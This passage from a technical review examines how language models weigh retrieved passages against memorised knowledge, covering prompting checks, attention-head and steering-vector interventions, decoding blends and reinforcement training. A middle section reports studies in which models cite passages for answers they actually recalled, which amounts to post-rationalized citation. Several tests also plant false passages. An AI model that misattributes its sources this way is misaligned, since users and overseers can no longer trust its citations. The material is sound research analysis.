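With GPT-4o-mini, the whole procedure scored 78.5 on HOVER, a set of 4,000 claims based on Wikipedia, compared with 75.2 for the best competing procedure and 74.1 for a single prompt. The scores are macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight. On EX-FEVER, the corresponding scores were 83.8, 81.0 and 74.5.

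Quoting contributed only a small part of the improvement. Without the quoting check, scores fell by 0.6 to 1.2 points on HOVER and 2.5 to 2.7 on EX-FEVER, depending on how many documents a claim required. Without the reasoning check, they fell by 2.6 to 3.9 points. Even the smaller drop may not be due to quoting, because removing the quoting check also removed the model's second attempt. A control would have the model answer flagged questions again without a quotation.

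Zhao and colleagues gave the model the correct evidence for every claim, so their results don't show what happens when a search fails. Even with that evidence, 33 of 40 sampled errors arose when the model answered the smaller questions. In about 24 of those 33, the model made something up, which quoting should prevent.

### Why matching answers prove little

The two answers will also match whenever memory and the evidence are both right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a correct document. It remembers 60 of the answers correctly and 40 incorrectly, and it ignores the document in 5 of those 40 cases. The check then flags 65 answers, of which only 5 are wrong. The other 60 were already right, but each still triggers an extra call.

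The check also misses errors that make the two answers differ. This happens when the model misreads the document and gives a third answer, or when it replaces a correct remembered answer with a false one from the document. The trigger is therefore designed for only one failure, memory overriding evidence, and most models in the conflict tests more often made the opposite mistake.

Altering the document, as in the conflict tests, is a better way to find out whether a model used it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced values such as dates throughout the retrieved passages. Six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters relied on memory and repeated the old value for 1.2 to 15.7% of the claims that gave a clear result.

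These rates depend on how believable the change is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the old date 4.6% of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The test therefore measures whether the model answers from memory instead of the altered passage, which isn't quite the same as whether it used memory the first time.

### What a quotation adds

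A program can check a quotation by searching the document for the quoted words. Quoting also puts the relevant sentence directly before the answer. But a model can choose an answer first and find a supporting passage afterwards, which researchers call post-rationalization.

A model can cite a passage for a claim that it actually remembered. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89 to 100% of the remembered claims carried a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages. The researchers had replaced the claimed value in the cited passages, so it no longer appeared there. Even so, an automatic checker that tests whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at finding the remembered claims.

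Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, changed which passage a model cited by copying four words into another passage. Qwen2.5-7B had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a passage about a Batman cartoon, the model cited that passage instead. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, this method changed 9 to 15% of the citations, although the original passage was still in the prompt.

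An exact quotation is harder to fabricate than a citation number. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that limits the model's quotations to continuous spans of the retrieved text. This guarantees that the quoted words are in the document, but the model can still quote a sentence that doesn't answer the question. In the tests reported in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), models were much better at citing the right document than at locating the exact evidence within it.

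A model that can quote evidence may still be unable to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, extended multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant text. Llama-3.1-8B could still copy the evidence perfectly for 970 of 1,000 problems, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with short prompts.

One procedure is to have the model recite the evidence and then answer from a new prompt containing only the recited text and the question. This improved GPT-4o's results by up to 4% on RULER, a set of tests with long inputs. Reciting the evidence helps because the system can then discard the rest of the input. But if the recited text leaves out the decisive sentence, the model can't recover it in the second call. *ReContext* (2026) describes a safer variant that repeats the selected evidence near the point of answering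 and keeps the full text in the prompt as a fallback.

### Stating both answers and resolving the conflict

Quoting always pulls the model towards the document, which is the wrong direction if the document is false. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a procedure that can go either way. Its name is Context-Driven Decomposition, and it borrows its terms from belief revision, the study of how to change beliefs when new information contradicts them. A single prompt takes the model through five steps:

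1. Extract the answer that the context implies.
2. State the answer from memory.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the claims responsible and judge whether they violate established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and give the most reliable answer.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to alter the passages for 2,250 questions, for example by swapping a name or contradicting a fact. They then tested the same model with several prompts.

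| Prompt | Accuracy with altered passages |
|---|---|
| Question only, no passage | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RAG prompt | 63.0% |
| "Think step by step" | 63.7% |
| Instruction to override passages that conflict with established facts | 73.5% |
| Five-step probe | 78.1% |
| Five steps with no useful content | 40.1% |

The single instruction accounts for 10.5 points of the probe's 15.1-point gain over the ordinary prompt, even though it told the model not to write any intermediate reasoning. Part of that 10.5-point gain probably comes from changing the task, because the ordinary prompt told the model to answer from the context. Writing out the steps added the remaining 4.6 points, mainly on swapped names and direct contradictions.

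Chen and colleagues included the five empty steps, such as restating the question, to test whether longer output was enough, and it clearly wasn't. But the last of these steps was also an instruction to answer from the context, and some of the low score may come from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much the content of the real steps helped.

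The probe did considerable damage when the passage was sound. Accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 84.9% with the ordinary prompt to 67.2%. At these rates, the probe would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the passages were false. Few search systems can be that bad. (It is also odd that the probe did better with altered passages than with sound ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the altered passages still contained useful evidence and that the scoring may have credited hedged answers.)

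The model also states its remembered answer with the passage still in its context, so it may "remember" the passage's answer and find no conflict. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this "prior" isn't a clean measure of memory. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by getting the remembered answer in a separate call without the evidence.

It is also unclear whether the written steps determine the answer. The researchers inserted a sentence into each model's written steps saying that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the context. Gemini's accuracy dropped from 78.1% to 28.0%, but the accuracy of three Claude models barely changed. The probe had raised the Claude models' accuracy by 2.2 to 4.6 points, so that improvement may not have come from resolving the conflict in writing.

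### One conflict through two procedures

Suppose a user asks which country holds the men's football World Cup. The model's training ended before the 2026 final, so its answer from memory is Argentina. A search returns a true passage: "Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. Argentina had won in 2022." The table shows how the quoting check and the belief-revision probe should handle this case.

| Step | Quoting check | Belief-revision probe |
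|---|---|---|
| Answer with the passage | "Argentina", because the model ignored it | The passage implies "Spain" |
| Answer from memory | "Argentina", in a separate prompt | "Argentina", with the passage in view |
| Comparison | The answers match, so the system flags them | The answers conflict |
| Second look | The model quotes "Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final" | The model considers whether Spain could have won since its training ended |
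| Final answer | Spain | Spain |

The quoting check fails if the model quotes the second sentence of the passage instead. "Argentina had won in 2022" is a real quotation that seems to support the remembered answer, and a program that only checks whether the quoted words appear in the passage would accept it.

The probe can fail at the fourth step. The model is instructed to check whether the claim violates established facts, but not whether those facts could have changed. If it treats its memory as established history, it may decide that the passage is wrong and answer "Argentina".

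If someone had planted the same passage before the final, both procedures would have reached the wrong answer by the same steps. The model needs more information, such as today's date or the reliability of the source, to tell the two situations apart.

### Judging each document before answering

In *From Facts to Conclusions*, Jain, Mehrishi and colleagues (2025) had models assess the documents in a structured written trace before answering. The model labels each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting it or irrelevant, and notes the key fact. It then identifies the type of conflict, such as outdated information, misinformation or a difference of opinion. Finally, it explains how it will handle the conflict and either answers with citations or refuses.

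The model follows this procedure for every question, so it needs no trigger. The document notes and citations tie the answer to the documents. But the procedure deals with conflicts between documents and doesn't have the model state what it remembers, so memory could still influence how the model judges each document.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their models to write these traces, so their main results belong with those on trained policies. They also tried two related methods with prompts alone on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models should have refused 128 of the test questions because the documents didn't contain enough evidence. When the prompt asked for notes on each document, the models refused none of these questions. When it included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, they refused between 32 and 85. Writing about the evidence evidently doesn't ensure that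 a model without this fine-tuning will refuse when evidence is missing.

The researchers also tested the stages separately in the fine-tuned models by replacing the model's work with correct annotations. Correct document notes improved every measure of grounding and citation. A correct conflict label improved only how well the response suited the type of conflict, by 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the grounding therefore seems to come from the notes.

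### Retrieving evidence in steps

All these procedures work with documents the system has already found. In iterative retrieval, the model instead searches again as it reasons. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models on 1,186 chemistry questions that require one to four linked facts.

The system first searches with the user's question and retrieves ten passages, and the model writes a partial answer. If the model judges that something is missing, it searches for the next missing fact and grounds the next part of its answer in the new passages. Otherwise, it finishes. The system runs at most five searches in total. At each step, the model sees the ten newest passages, up to two from each earlier search, and its own partial answers.

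On average, the models answered 37.2% of the questions correctly from memory and 69.1% when given all the paragraphs each question was written from. With iterative retrieval, which searches in steps, they answered 80.9% correctly, almost 12 percentage points more than with the paragraphs that were supposed to be ideal evidence.

Most of that advantage came from extra reasoning, at least in the three configurations where Astaraki and colleagues tested this. They gave the models the same perfect evidence and asked them to reason step by step before answering.

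| Model | Perfect evidence | Perfect evidence, step-by-step reasoning | Iterative retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

Reasoning over the fixed evidence produced about four-fifths of the improvement in each case, and iterative retrieval added another 3 to 4 points. Longer output can't explain those extra points for the standard version of Claude, which wrote fewer tokens on average with iterative retrieval (715) than with step-by-step reasoning over the perfect evidence (910).

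Astaraki and colleagues attribute the advantage to basing each search on the latest partial answer, which lets the model work on one step at a time and change direction when an early guess looks wrong. They also argue that iteration keeps the text short, but this was not true in their own set-up. The perfect evidence for a four-step question was only about 750 tokens long, while a late step of iterative retrieval could include 18 passages of up to 220 words each. Some of those passages may have contained useful facts missing from the "perfect" paragraphs, which would also help explain the result.

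The process can go wrong when the model follows a misleading early result. In one type of failure, it kept searching for a chemical family similar to the right one. Accuracy was 30.9% on questions where this happened and 84.8% on the others, though harder questions probably made the mistake more likely. Models also failed to use what they found. When the searches had covered every fact in the chain but the model still answered wrongly, the right answer was somewhere in the retrieved text 58.6% of the time.

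### Correct memories lost to retrieval

Retrieval sometimes replaced a correct memory with a wrong answer. Astaraki and colleagues took the questions that each model had answered correctly without documents and counted how many it got wrong with iterative retrieval. On average, models got 6.7% of these questions wrong. The rate was 14.1% for Mistral Large, 11.7% for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

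The models answered only about 37% of the questions correctly without documents, so the average loss was about 2.5 questions in every 100. This is small compared with the gain from retrieval, but it would matter more in a field where the model already answers most questions correctly. Some of the losses may also be lucky guesses that the model didn't repeat. Asking the same questions twice without documents would show how many.

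A model can keep search results from changing its remembered answer by not searching, but then it may leave the answer unverified. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were told to gather evidence even when they thought they knew the answer. On multi-step questions that it had answered correctly from memory, GPT-5 still stopped after the first search 31.8% of the time without having found all the evidence, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did.

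### Costs and the source of the gains

The table compares each procedure with the closest available control. The tests used different questions and models, so the gains aren't comparable between rows.

| Procedure | Gain over the closest control | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting check | 0.6 to 2.7 points over the same procedure without it | One extra call per question, or two if the answers match |
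| Belief-revision probe | 4.6 points over a single instruction about conflicts | Three times an ordinary RAG answer |
| Iterative retrieval | 3 to 4 points over step-by-step reasoning with perfect evidence | Up to five searches; 449 output tokens with GPT-4o, compared with 262 for the control |
| Reciting, then answering in a new prompt | Up to 4% over answering from the long prompt | Two calls |

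Zhao and colleagues' basic procedure, in the first row, takes about seven calls for a claim with one unnamed entity and two smaller questions. Answering without evidence adds three calls, and the two kinds of check can add another seven. Jain and colleagues' method uses only one call, but the fine-tuned models' outputs were about ten times as long as those of models trained to give only the answer.

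In the two studies that measured the effect of step-by-step reasoning separately, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the chemistry questions by almost 22 points, but Gemini's accuracy with altered passages by less than one point. The chemistry evidence was correct but hard to combine. With the altered passages, answering correctly meant not trusting the passage, and a short instruction to doubt it helped far more than step-by-step reasoning.

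A good trigger would reduce processing by running the longer procedure only where it is needed. Chen and colleagues had Gemini rate how strongly each passage contradicted the model's own answer, then used the probe for the 30% of questions with the highest ratings. This cut processing from about 3 times that of an ordinary answer to 1.6 times and gave an accuracy of 68.5%. The ratings barely helped, since choosing 30% of the questions at random would have given about 67.5%. Every passage in the test was altered, so the test couldn't show whether the trigger would avoid using the probe on sound passages, where the full probe did harm.

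## Changing the choice inside the network

The procedures in the previous section change what a model reads. Researchers can also change the model's computation while it answers. These experiments can show which parts of the network determine whether the model relies on memory or context, and some produce a setting that an operator could turn up or down. Because they require access to the model's internals, most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

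### Memory heads and context heads

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers for the final token into probabilities for the next token.

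Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the conflict between memory and prompt through GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1,200 attention heads. They used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", only for countries whose capitals the model knew. Then they blocked the flow of information to the final token from one part of the prompt at a time.

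When the model was answering from memory, blocking "Rome" in the middle to late layers made the remembered answer more likely, while blocking the passage's mention of "France" made it less likely. At the final token, the model was apparently using the country's name to recall "Paris" while also copying "Rome" from the passage.

Jin and colleagues concluded that some attention heads in the later layers (memory heads) recall the stored answer, while others (context heads) copy the one supplied in the context. If so, switching off one group should let the other determine the answer. Their method, PH3, switched off one group or the other in eight models. On questions about capitals, it could raise the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share of answers taken from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

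### Heads that do both jobs

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tried the same idea on longer passages that argued for the false answer, and found that some heads' effects reversed. In Gemma-2b, they took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer when the conflicting context was a single sentence. When it was a coherent paragraph, two of the four had the opposite effect when removed. Removing one of these raised the probability by 0.13 with the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. The same head can therefore favour memory or context, depending on what it receives from earlier layers.

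This makes it risky to combine interventions. When shown coherent false paragraphs, Gemma gave the remembered answer a probability of only 0.03. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 0.14.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal with a theoretical two-layer network that has one head per layer. Both heads look like context heads, because the first prepares the information that the second copies. When the first is removed, the second stops copying and recalls the stored fact instead. A method that removes both heads to make the network recall the fact therefore also removes the head that would recall it.

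Their own method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), selects only heads whose adjustment doesn't hurt under any type of conflict. It then runs the model normally and saves those heads' outputs. In a second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs at the same places. All the corrections come from the first, unmodified run, so changing an early head can't distort the correction for a later one.

The table shows how often Gemma-2b gave the right answer from memory, averaged over six kinds of fact, such as capitals and book authors.

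| Intervention | No conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE with a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

PH3 lowered scores by 17 points when there was no conflict, presumably because the heads it removed were also useful in those cases. JuICE avoided this loss and needed only four examples to select its heads, compared with 200 for PH3. The written instruction was a weak baseline because these were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions.

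JuICE can also make a model rely more on the context. In the NQ-Swap question set, a false answer replaces the correct one in each passage, as in Longpre and colleagues' tests. On these questions, JuICE raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 38.7% to 58.4% in Gemma-2b, and from 18.5% to 35.3% in Llama-3-8B.

### A single direction that flips the answer

Minder and colleagues looked for the mechanism that chooses between context and memory, rather than the heads that supply the answers. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to use or ignore the context as instructed. They then ran it on pairs of prompts that differed only in that instruction, and copied the attention outputs at the final token from one run into the other.

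Transplanting layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer. But the context's answer had a low probability until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seemed to carry the instruction rather than the answer.

The researchers then searched the residual stream after layer 16 for a single direction that carried this information. They trained a vector u, of length 1, until swapping only the part of the residual stream that lay along u flipped the answer. After that, they could delete the instruction from the prompt and set the value themselves:

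h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

Here h is the residual stream at the final token, and u · h measures how far it extends along u. The formula replaces that amount with a chosen value, c. Setting c to 6 made the model answer from the context, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory. Pair accuracy, which requires the right answer from both sources, was 83% in the fine-tuned model, compared with 95% when the prompt contained the written instruction.

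The direction must have existed before the fine-tuning, because the same u also worked in models that had not been trained on the task. It gave a pair accuracy of 73% in the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and did even better in the base model when the prompt included ten worked examples. The fine-tuning probably taught the model to set the direction correctly. We would learn little about ordinary models from a direction that fine-tuning had created.

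A comparison of differently trained versions of Llama supports this. The more the two instructions changed the value along u, the better the version performed, with a correlation of 0.908. Changing this value also changed the answer, whereas Kawada and Kellis had found a signal in Llama that a classifier could read but that did not affect the answer when they changed it.

The direction can't supply an ability that a model lacks. Pair accuracy was 0% in the base model without worked examples, which Minder and colleagues attribute to the model not being trained to follow instructions. They found similar directions in Gemma 2 and Mistral, but had to learn a separate one for each model family.

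### Steering with a difference of averages

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a direction without training one. They recorded a model's activations at the end of many questions asked alone, and again when a false passage came before each question. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean activation without the passage − mean activation with the passage

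To steer the model, they add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream h:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should favour memory, a negative one should favour the context, and zero leaves the model unchanged. The researchers apply the change only at the last token of the prompt, in the one layer where the two averages point in the most different directions.

The table shows the results on NQ-Swap for only the questions that each model answered correctly without a passage. An answer that mentioned both candidates, or neither, did not count toward either source.

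| Model | Memory answers, unsteered | Steered to memory | Context answers, unsteered | Steered to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 60.2% |

The vector moved all four models in both directions, but control was far from complete. In one failure, a false sentence placed Antarctica's George V Coast in Africa, and the steered model still answered "Africa" at the strongest setting shown. On the same questions, Lou and colleagues measured 53.4% and 54.5% for Llama steered with JuICE, which adjusts individual heads. Their simpler method did slightly better.

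It is less clear what the vector represents. The two sets of prompts differ in whether there is a conflict and in whether there is a passage. To separate these differences, the researchers built two more vectors, one from passages that agreed with memory and one from irrelevant passages. All three vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90, where 1 would mean identical directions.

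On a set of coherent false passages called ParaConflict, the original vector raised memory answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, and the vector from irrelevant passages raised them to 74.0%. Much of the increase in memory answers may therefore come from making the model behave as if it had no passage. The increase in context answers depended more on the conflict. The original vector raised context answers from 81.7% to 96.5%, but the vector from irrelevant passages raised them only to 83.2%.

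Strong steering can also leave fewer usable results. When the researchers applied Llama's NQ-Swap vector to four other sets of questions, they calculated success rates using only the outputs they counted as valid. On MemoTrap, which asks for unusual endings to familiar sayings, the rate of memory answers rose from 67.0% of 624 outputs to 85.6% of 465, but the number of memory answers fell from about 418 to 398. The number also fell slightly on CounterFact, although the reported rate rose from 36.1% to 48.1%. On ParaConflict, nearly all the outputs remained valid, and the number of memory answers rose along with the rate.

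### Transfer to search results, conversations and rules

Lou and colleagues next used the NQ-Swap vector on longer tasks, without fitting a new vector for any of them. This time they used it only to make the model rely more on its prompt. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | What the prompt supplies | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Deliberately false search results | 62.0 | 82.0 |
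| CRAG | Search results from the web | 23.7 | 25.8 |
| LoCoMo | A long conversation | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | An earlier conversation and a later message | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| LongMemEval | Past chats with a user | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| IFEval | Rules for the form of the answer | 33.6 | 35.0 |
| FollowBench | Rules on content and style | 14.5 | 14.9 |

The 20-point gain on RGB means the model repeated false answers more often, because the test gives credit for the answer in the false passage. For example, steering changed the model's answer about who won the 2020 US presidential election from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. On CRAG, where the passages are real and the score rewards correct answers, the gain was about 2 points.

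The small gains on conversations and rules suggest that the vector affects attention to the prompt in general, since most of these tasks involve no remembered fact that contradicts the prompt. However, the paper's examples of these gains use positive values of α, which should favour memory according to its formula. The researchers may have reversed the sign for these tests, but the discrepancy makes the transfer results less certain than those on NQ-Swap.

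### Is memory harder to restore?

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, also steered models in both directions, but found one direction much easier than the other. They tested Gemma2-2B and T5Gemma-2B, which have 2 billion parameters each, and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

Their vector comes from a better-matched comparison, because both sets of prompts contain the false answer. In one set, for example, a relevant sentence claims that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas. In the other, an irrelevant sentence describes the Americas as a popular source of heirloom seeds. The vector is the average activation with irrelevant sentences minus the average with relevant ones.

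To induce copying, the researchers started from vague sentences that the models normally ignored, such as a remark that official logs include an entry for the false answer. Adding the vector with a coefficient of −3 was enough to make the models copy, whether it was added at the subject of the question, at the false answer or at the final token. This barely affected fluency.

When the starting sentences stated the false answer with authority, restoring recall took a steering coefficient of +30 and worked only at the tokens of the false answer. It also sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is. In Gemma, steering at those tokens reduced later attention to the false answer and increased attention to the subject, and the remembered answer then became more likely than the false one.

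At its best, steering toward recall was at least as successful as steering toward copying. The highest rates of remembered answers on PopQA were 66% in Gemma2-2B, 74% in T5Gemma and 25% in OLMo-2. The highest rates of copied answers were 34%, 46% and 15%, although the paper elsewhere describes similar figures as the models' recall before steering. The two kinds of steering differ in how much effort they need and how much they damage fluency.

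The tenfold difference in steering strength is only a rough estimate. Farahani and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100, so the minimum for recall could be anywhere between 3 and 30. The two tests also differed in difficulty, since overriding an authoritative statement is harder than drawing attention to a vague one. And the prompt told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there and to use their own knowledge only if the answer was absent or unclear, so steering towards recall had to overcome that instruction as well as the passage.

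### Comparing the two steering studies

Both studies found that steering can make a model answer from memory again, and that success rates differed between steering toward memory and steering toward the context. In three of Lou and colleagues' four models, steering toward memory produced the larger gain. This is compatible with Farahani and colleagues' result, because a large gain can still require strong steering.

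The strengths that Lou and colleagues used on the four other question sets show a mild asymmetry of the same kind. For Llama, they used strengths of 1.6 to 3.0 towards memory and 1.0 to 2.0 towards context. On each set, the push towards memory was 1.1 to 3 times as strong as the push towards context.

The studies disagree about where steering works. Farahani and colleagues conclude that the final token is too late to restore recall, because the model has already accepted the context. But Lou and colleagues restored recall by steering at that token, as did Minder and colleagues. Their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their steering prompts contained no instruction to copy.

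Any of these differences could explain the result, as could the different vectors. A researcher could test this by adding Farahani and colleagues' vector at the final token of a larger model, with and without their copying instruction. Until then, the claim that recall is fragile applies to small models instructed to copy.

### Amplifying the passage

If copying is easier to induce, a mild intervention may be enough when an operator only wants more faithful answers. *Resonant Context Anchoring* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that acts inside the attention heads.

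An attention head gives each earlier token a score, s, for how well it matches what the current token needs. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses those weights to combine the information from each token, called its value vector. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models often find the right part of the passage, but that its information is too faint beside what the feed-forward blocks add from memory. They therefore leave the weights alone and multiply each value vector from the context by:

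λ = 1 + γ ln(1 + eˢ)

The setting γ controls the overall strength. With γ at 0.04, a token with a score of 5 becomes 20% stronger, and a token with a very negative score hardly changes.

On NQ-Swap, this raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 60.6% to 64.5% in Llama-3-8B and from 76.1% to 77.5% in the 70-billion-parameter version. The best values of γ were 0.04 and 0.05. At 0.12, the rates fell to 52.1% and 68.2%, below those of the unmodified models, so the method works only within a narrow range of γ.

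The gains are consistent with a faint signal, but they are too small to show that this is the main reason models ignore a passage. Zhao and colleagues call the method safe enough to leave on all the time because scores barely changed on questions with no context or irrelevant context. For example, accuracy on TriviaQA went from 56.58% to 56.52%. These tests don't cover the main danger, a relevant passage that is false. Every answer gained on NQ-Swap is a false one that the model would otherwise have avoided.

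Results on NQ-Swap are also hard to compare between papers. Before any intervention, Llama models of about 8 billion parameters followed the passage 18.5% of the time in Li and colleagues' test, 49.4% in Lou and colleagues' and 60.6% in this one. These gaps are larger than most of the improvements from the interventions. The tests used different versions of Llama, different prompts and different selections of questions.

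### Blending two predictions

Another approach leaves the layers alone and changes the probabilities from which the model picks its next token. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, call their version CK-PLUG. At each step, the model predicts the next token twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without it. CK-PLUG then gives each candidate token x a score:

score(x) = α log p₀(x) + (1 − α) log[p₁(x)/p₀(x)]

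p₀ is the probability without the passage, and p₁ is the probability with it. The first term represents memory, and the second represents what the passage adds. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each term counts and is unrelated to the α in the steering formulas. CK-PLUG considers only the leading candidates under either term and converts their scores back into probabilities.

Suppose a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final is asked to name the champion. Without a passage, it gives Argentina a probability of 0.9 and Spain 0.01. With a passage reporting that Spain won, the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.6. If α is 1, only memory counts, and the odds are 90 to 1 for Argentina. If α is 0, the score depends only on the factor by which the passage changed each answer's probability, and the odds are 180 to 1 for Spain. If α is 0.5, the two terms have equal weight and the score is half of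 log p₁, so the candidates rank as they ordinarily would with the passage, and Spain leads by 1.4 to 1.

Changing every token in this way would damage the text, so CK-PLUG first checks for a conflict. It calculates the entropy of each prediction, which is higher when the model is less certain, and takes the difference:

confidence gain = entropy without the passage − entropy with the passage

A negative value means the passage has made the model less certain. CK-PLUG treats this as a sign of conflict and changes the probabilities only for tokens with negative values. When α was 0, Llama-3-8B gave either the remembered or the supplied answer in 82.4% of cases with this check, but in only 53.8% without it.

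*Parameters vs. Context* reports that, on questions with altered passages, raising α from 0 to 1 increased Llama-3-8B's memorization ratio from 9.9% to 71.9%. The ordinary model scored 43.5%. (The abstract gives the baseline as 42.1%, but that is the result with α at 0.5.) As a share of all replies, including those that matched neither answer, remembered answers rose from 7.3% to 57.6%, and answers from the passage fell from 63.5% to 22.5%.

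Even with α at 1, the model followed the false passage more than a fifth of the time. The conflict check may be part of the reason, because it is likely to miss the passages that influence a model most strongly. If the World Cup passage had raised Spain's probability to 0.98, for example, the model would have become more certain, and CK-PLUG would have left the token alone.

### When to move the lever

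An operator can't use any of these settings to determine which source is right, so a fixed setting has the same weakness as always trusting one source. Tests on NQ-Swap can't measure the harm from steering a model towards memory, because all the dataset's conflicting passages are false.

A fixed setting also lowers accuracy when there is no conflict. Lou and colleagues applied their steering to questions that the model had answered correctly without a passage. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 86% and 92% with steering towards context, and to between 81% and 98% even with steering towards memory, depending on the question set.

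Minder and colleagues leave the automatic choice of setting to future work. Bi and colleagues attempt it by calculating α from the model's confidence:

α = entropy with the passage / (entropy without the passage + entropy with the passage)

The less certain the model is after reading the passage, the more weight goes to memory. In tests with four models on six ordinary retrieval tasks, including factual questions, fact-checking and dialogue, scores improved in 20 of the 24 combinations and fell in the other four. Most of the gains were under 2 points, although Llama-2-7B gained 6.4 points on fact-checking. The losses ranged from 0.3 to 1.4 points.

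The formula that sets α automatically can only push the answer towards memory. CK-PLUG intervenes only when the passage has raised the entropy, and in that case α is always above 0.5, the value that leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. This may protect a model from a confusing or irrelevant passage, which would account for the small gains, but it can't help a model use a passage that corrects its memory.

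In the World Cup example, if all the remaining probability belongs to one other answer, the entropy rises from about 0.5 to 1.3 bits. This gives an α of about 0.72, and the rule changes the odds from 2 to 1 for Spain, the correct answer, to about 6 to 1 for Argentina, the outdated one.

The retrieval tasks don't show how often this happens, because they don't separate true corrections from false passages. A better test would use facts that the model remembers confidently, pair some with true updates and others with planted errors, and report the two groups separately. Based on its formula, CK-PLUG's automatic setting should improve answers in the group with planted errors and worsen them in the group with true updates.

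## Training a model to choose

Steering and blended predictions don't change a model's weights, so an operator or a formula still has to determine which source to favour. Training could teach the model to make that choice itself. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow an instruction saying which source to use, but most real prompts contain no such instruction. The answers rewarded in training determine how a model learns to choose without one.

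### Rewarding right answers from either source

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common method called GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

advantage = (R − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

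A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

This breaks down when the prompt includes a convincing false passage. If every answer in the group repeats the passage, every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a way around the problem, called Knowledgeable-R1. It has three steps for each training question:

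1. The model answers several times without the passage.
2. It answers several times with the passage.
3. The training program takes the answers from step 1 and treats them as if the model had written them with the passage in the prompt.

The steps train three behaviours: recalling accurately when there is no passage, using a passage when it helps, and keeping to memory when the passage misleads. The objective is the sum of three terms with equal weight:

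J = J(recall) + J(passage) + J(recall despite the passage)

Each term rewards the model for making answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. A limit on each change keeps a single update from altering the model too much.

The method pools the answers from steps 2 and 3 to compare the two sources. Suppose that three of four remembered answers are right and all four answers from the passage are wrong. The pool's average reward is 0.375, so the right remembered answers get an advantage of about +1.3 and the passage answers about −0.8. The model learns to prefer "France" even when the passage contains "Paris is in England", although it would rarely have written "France" there on its own.

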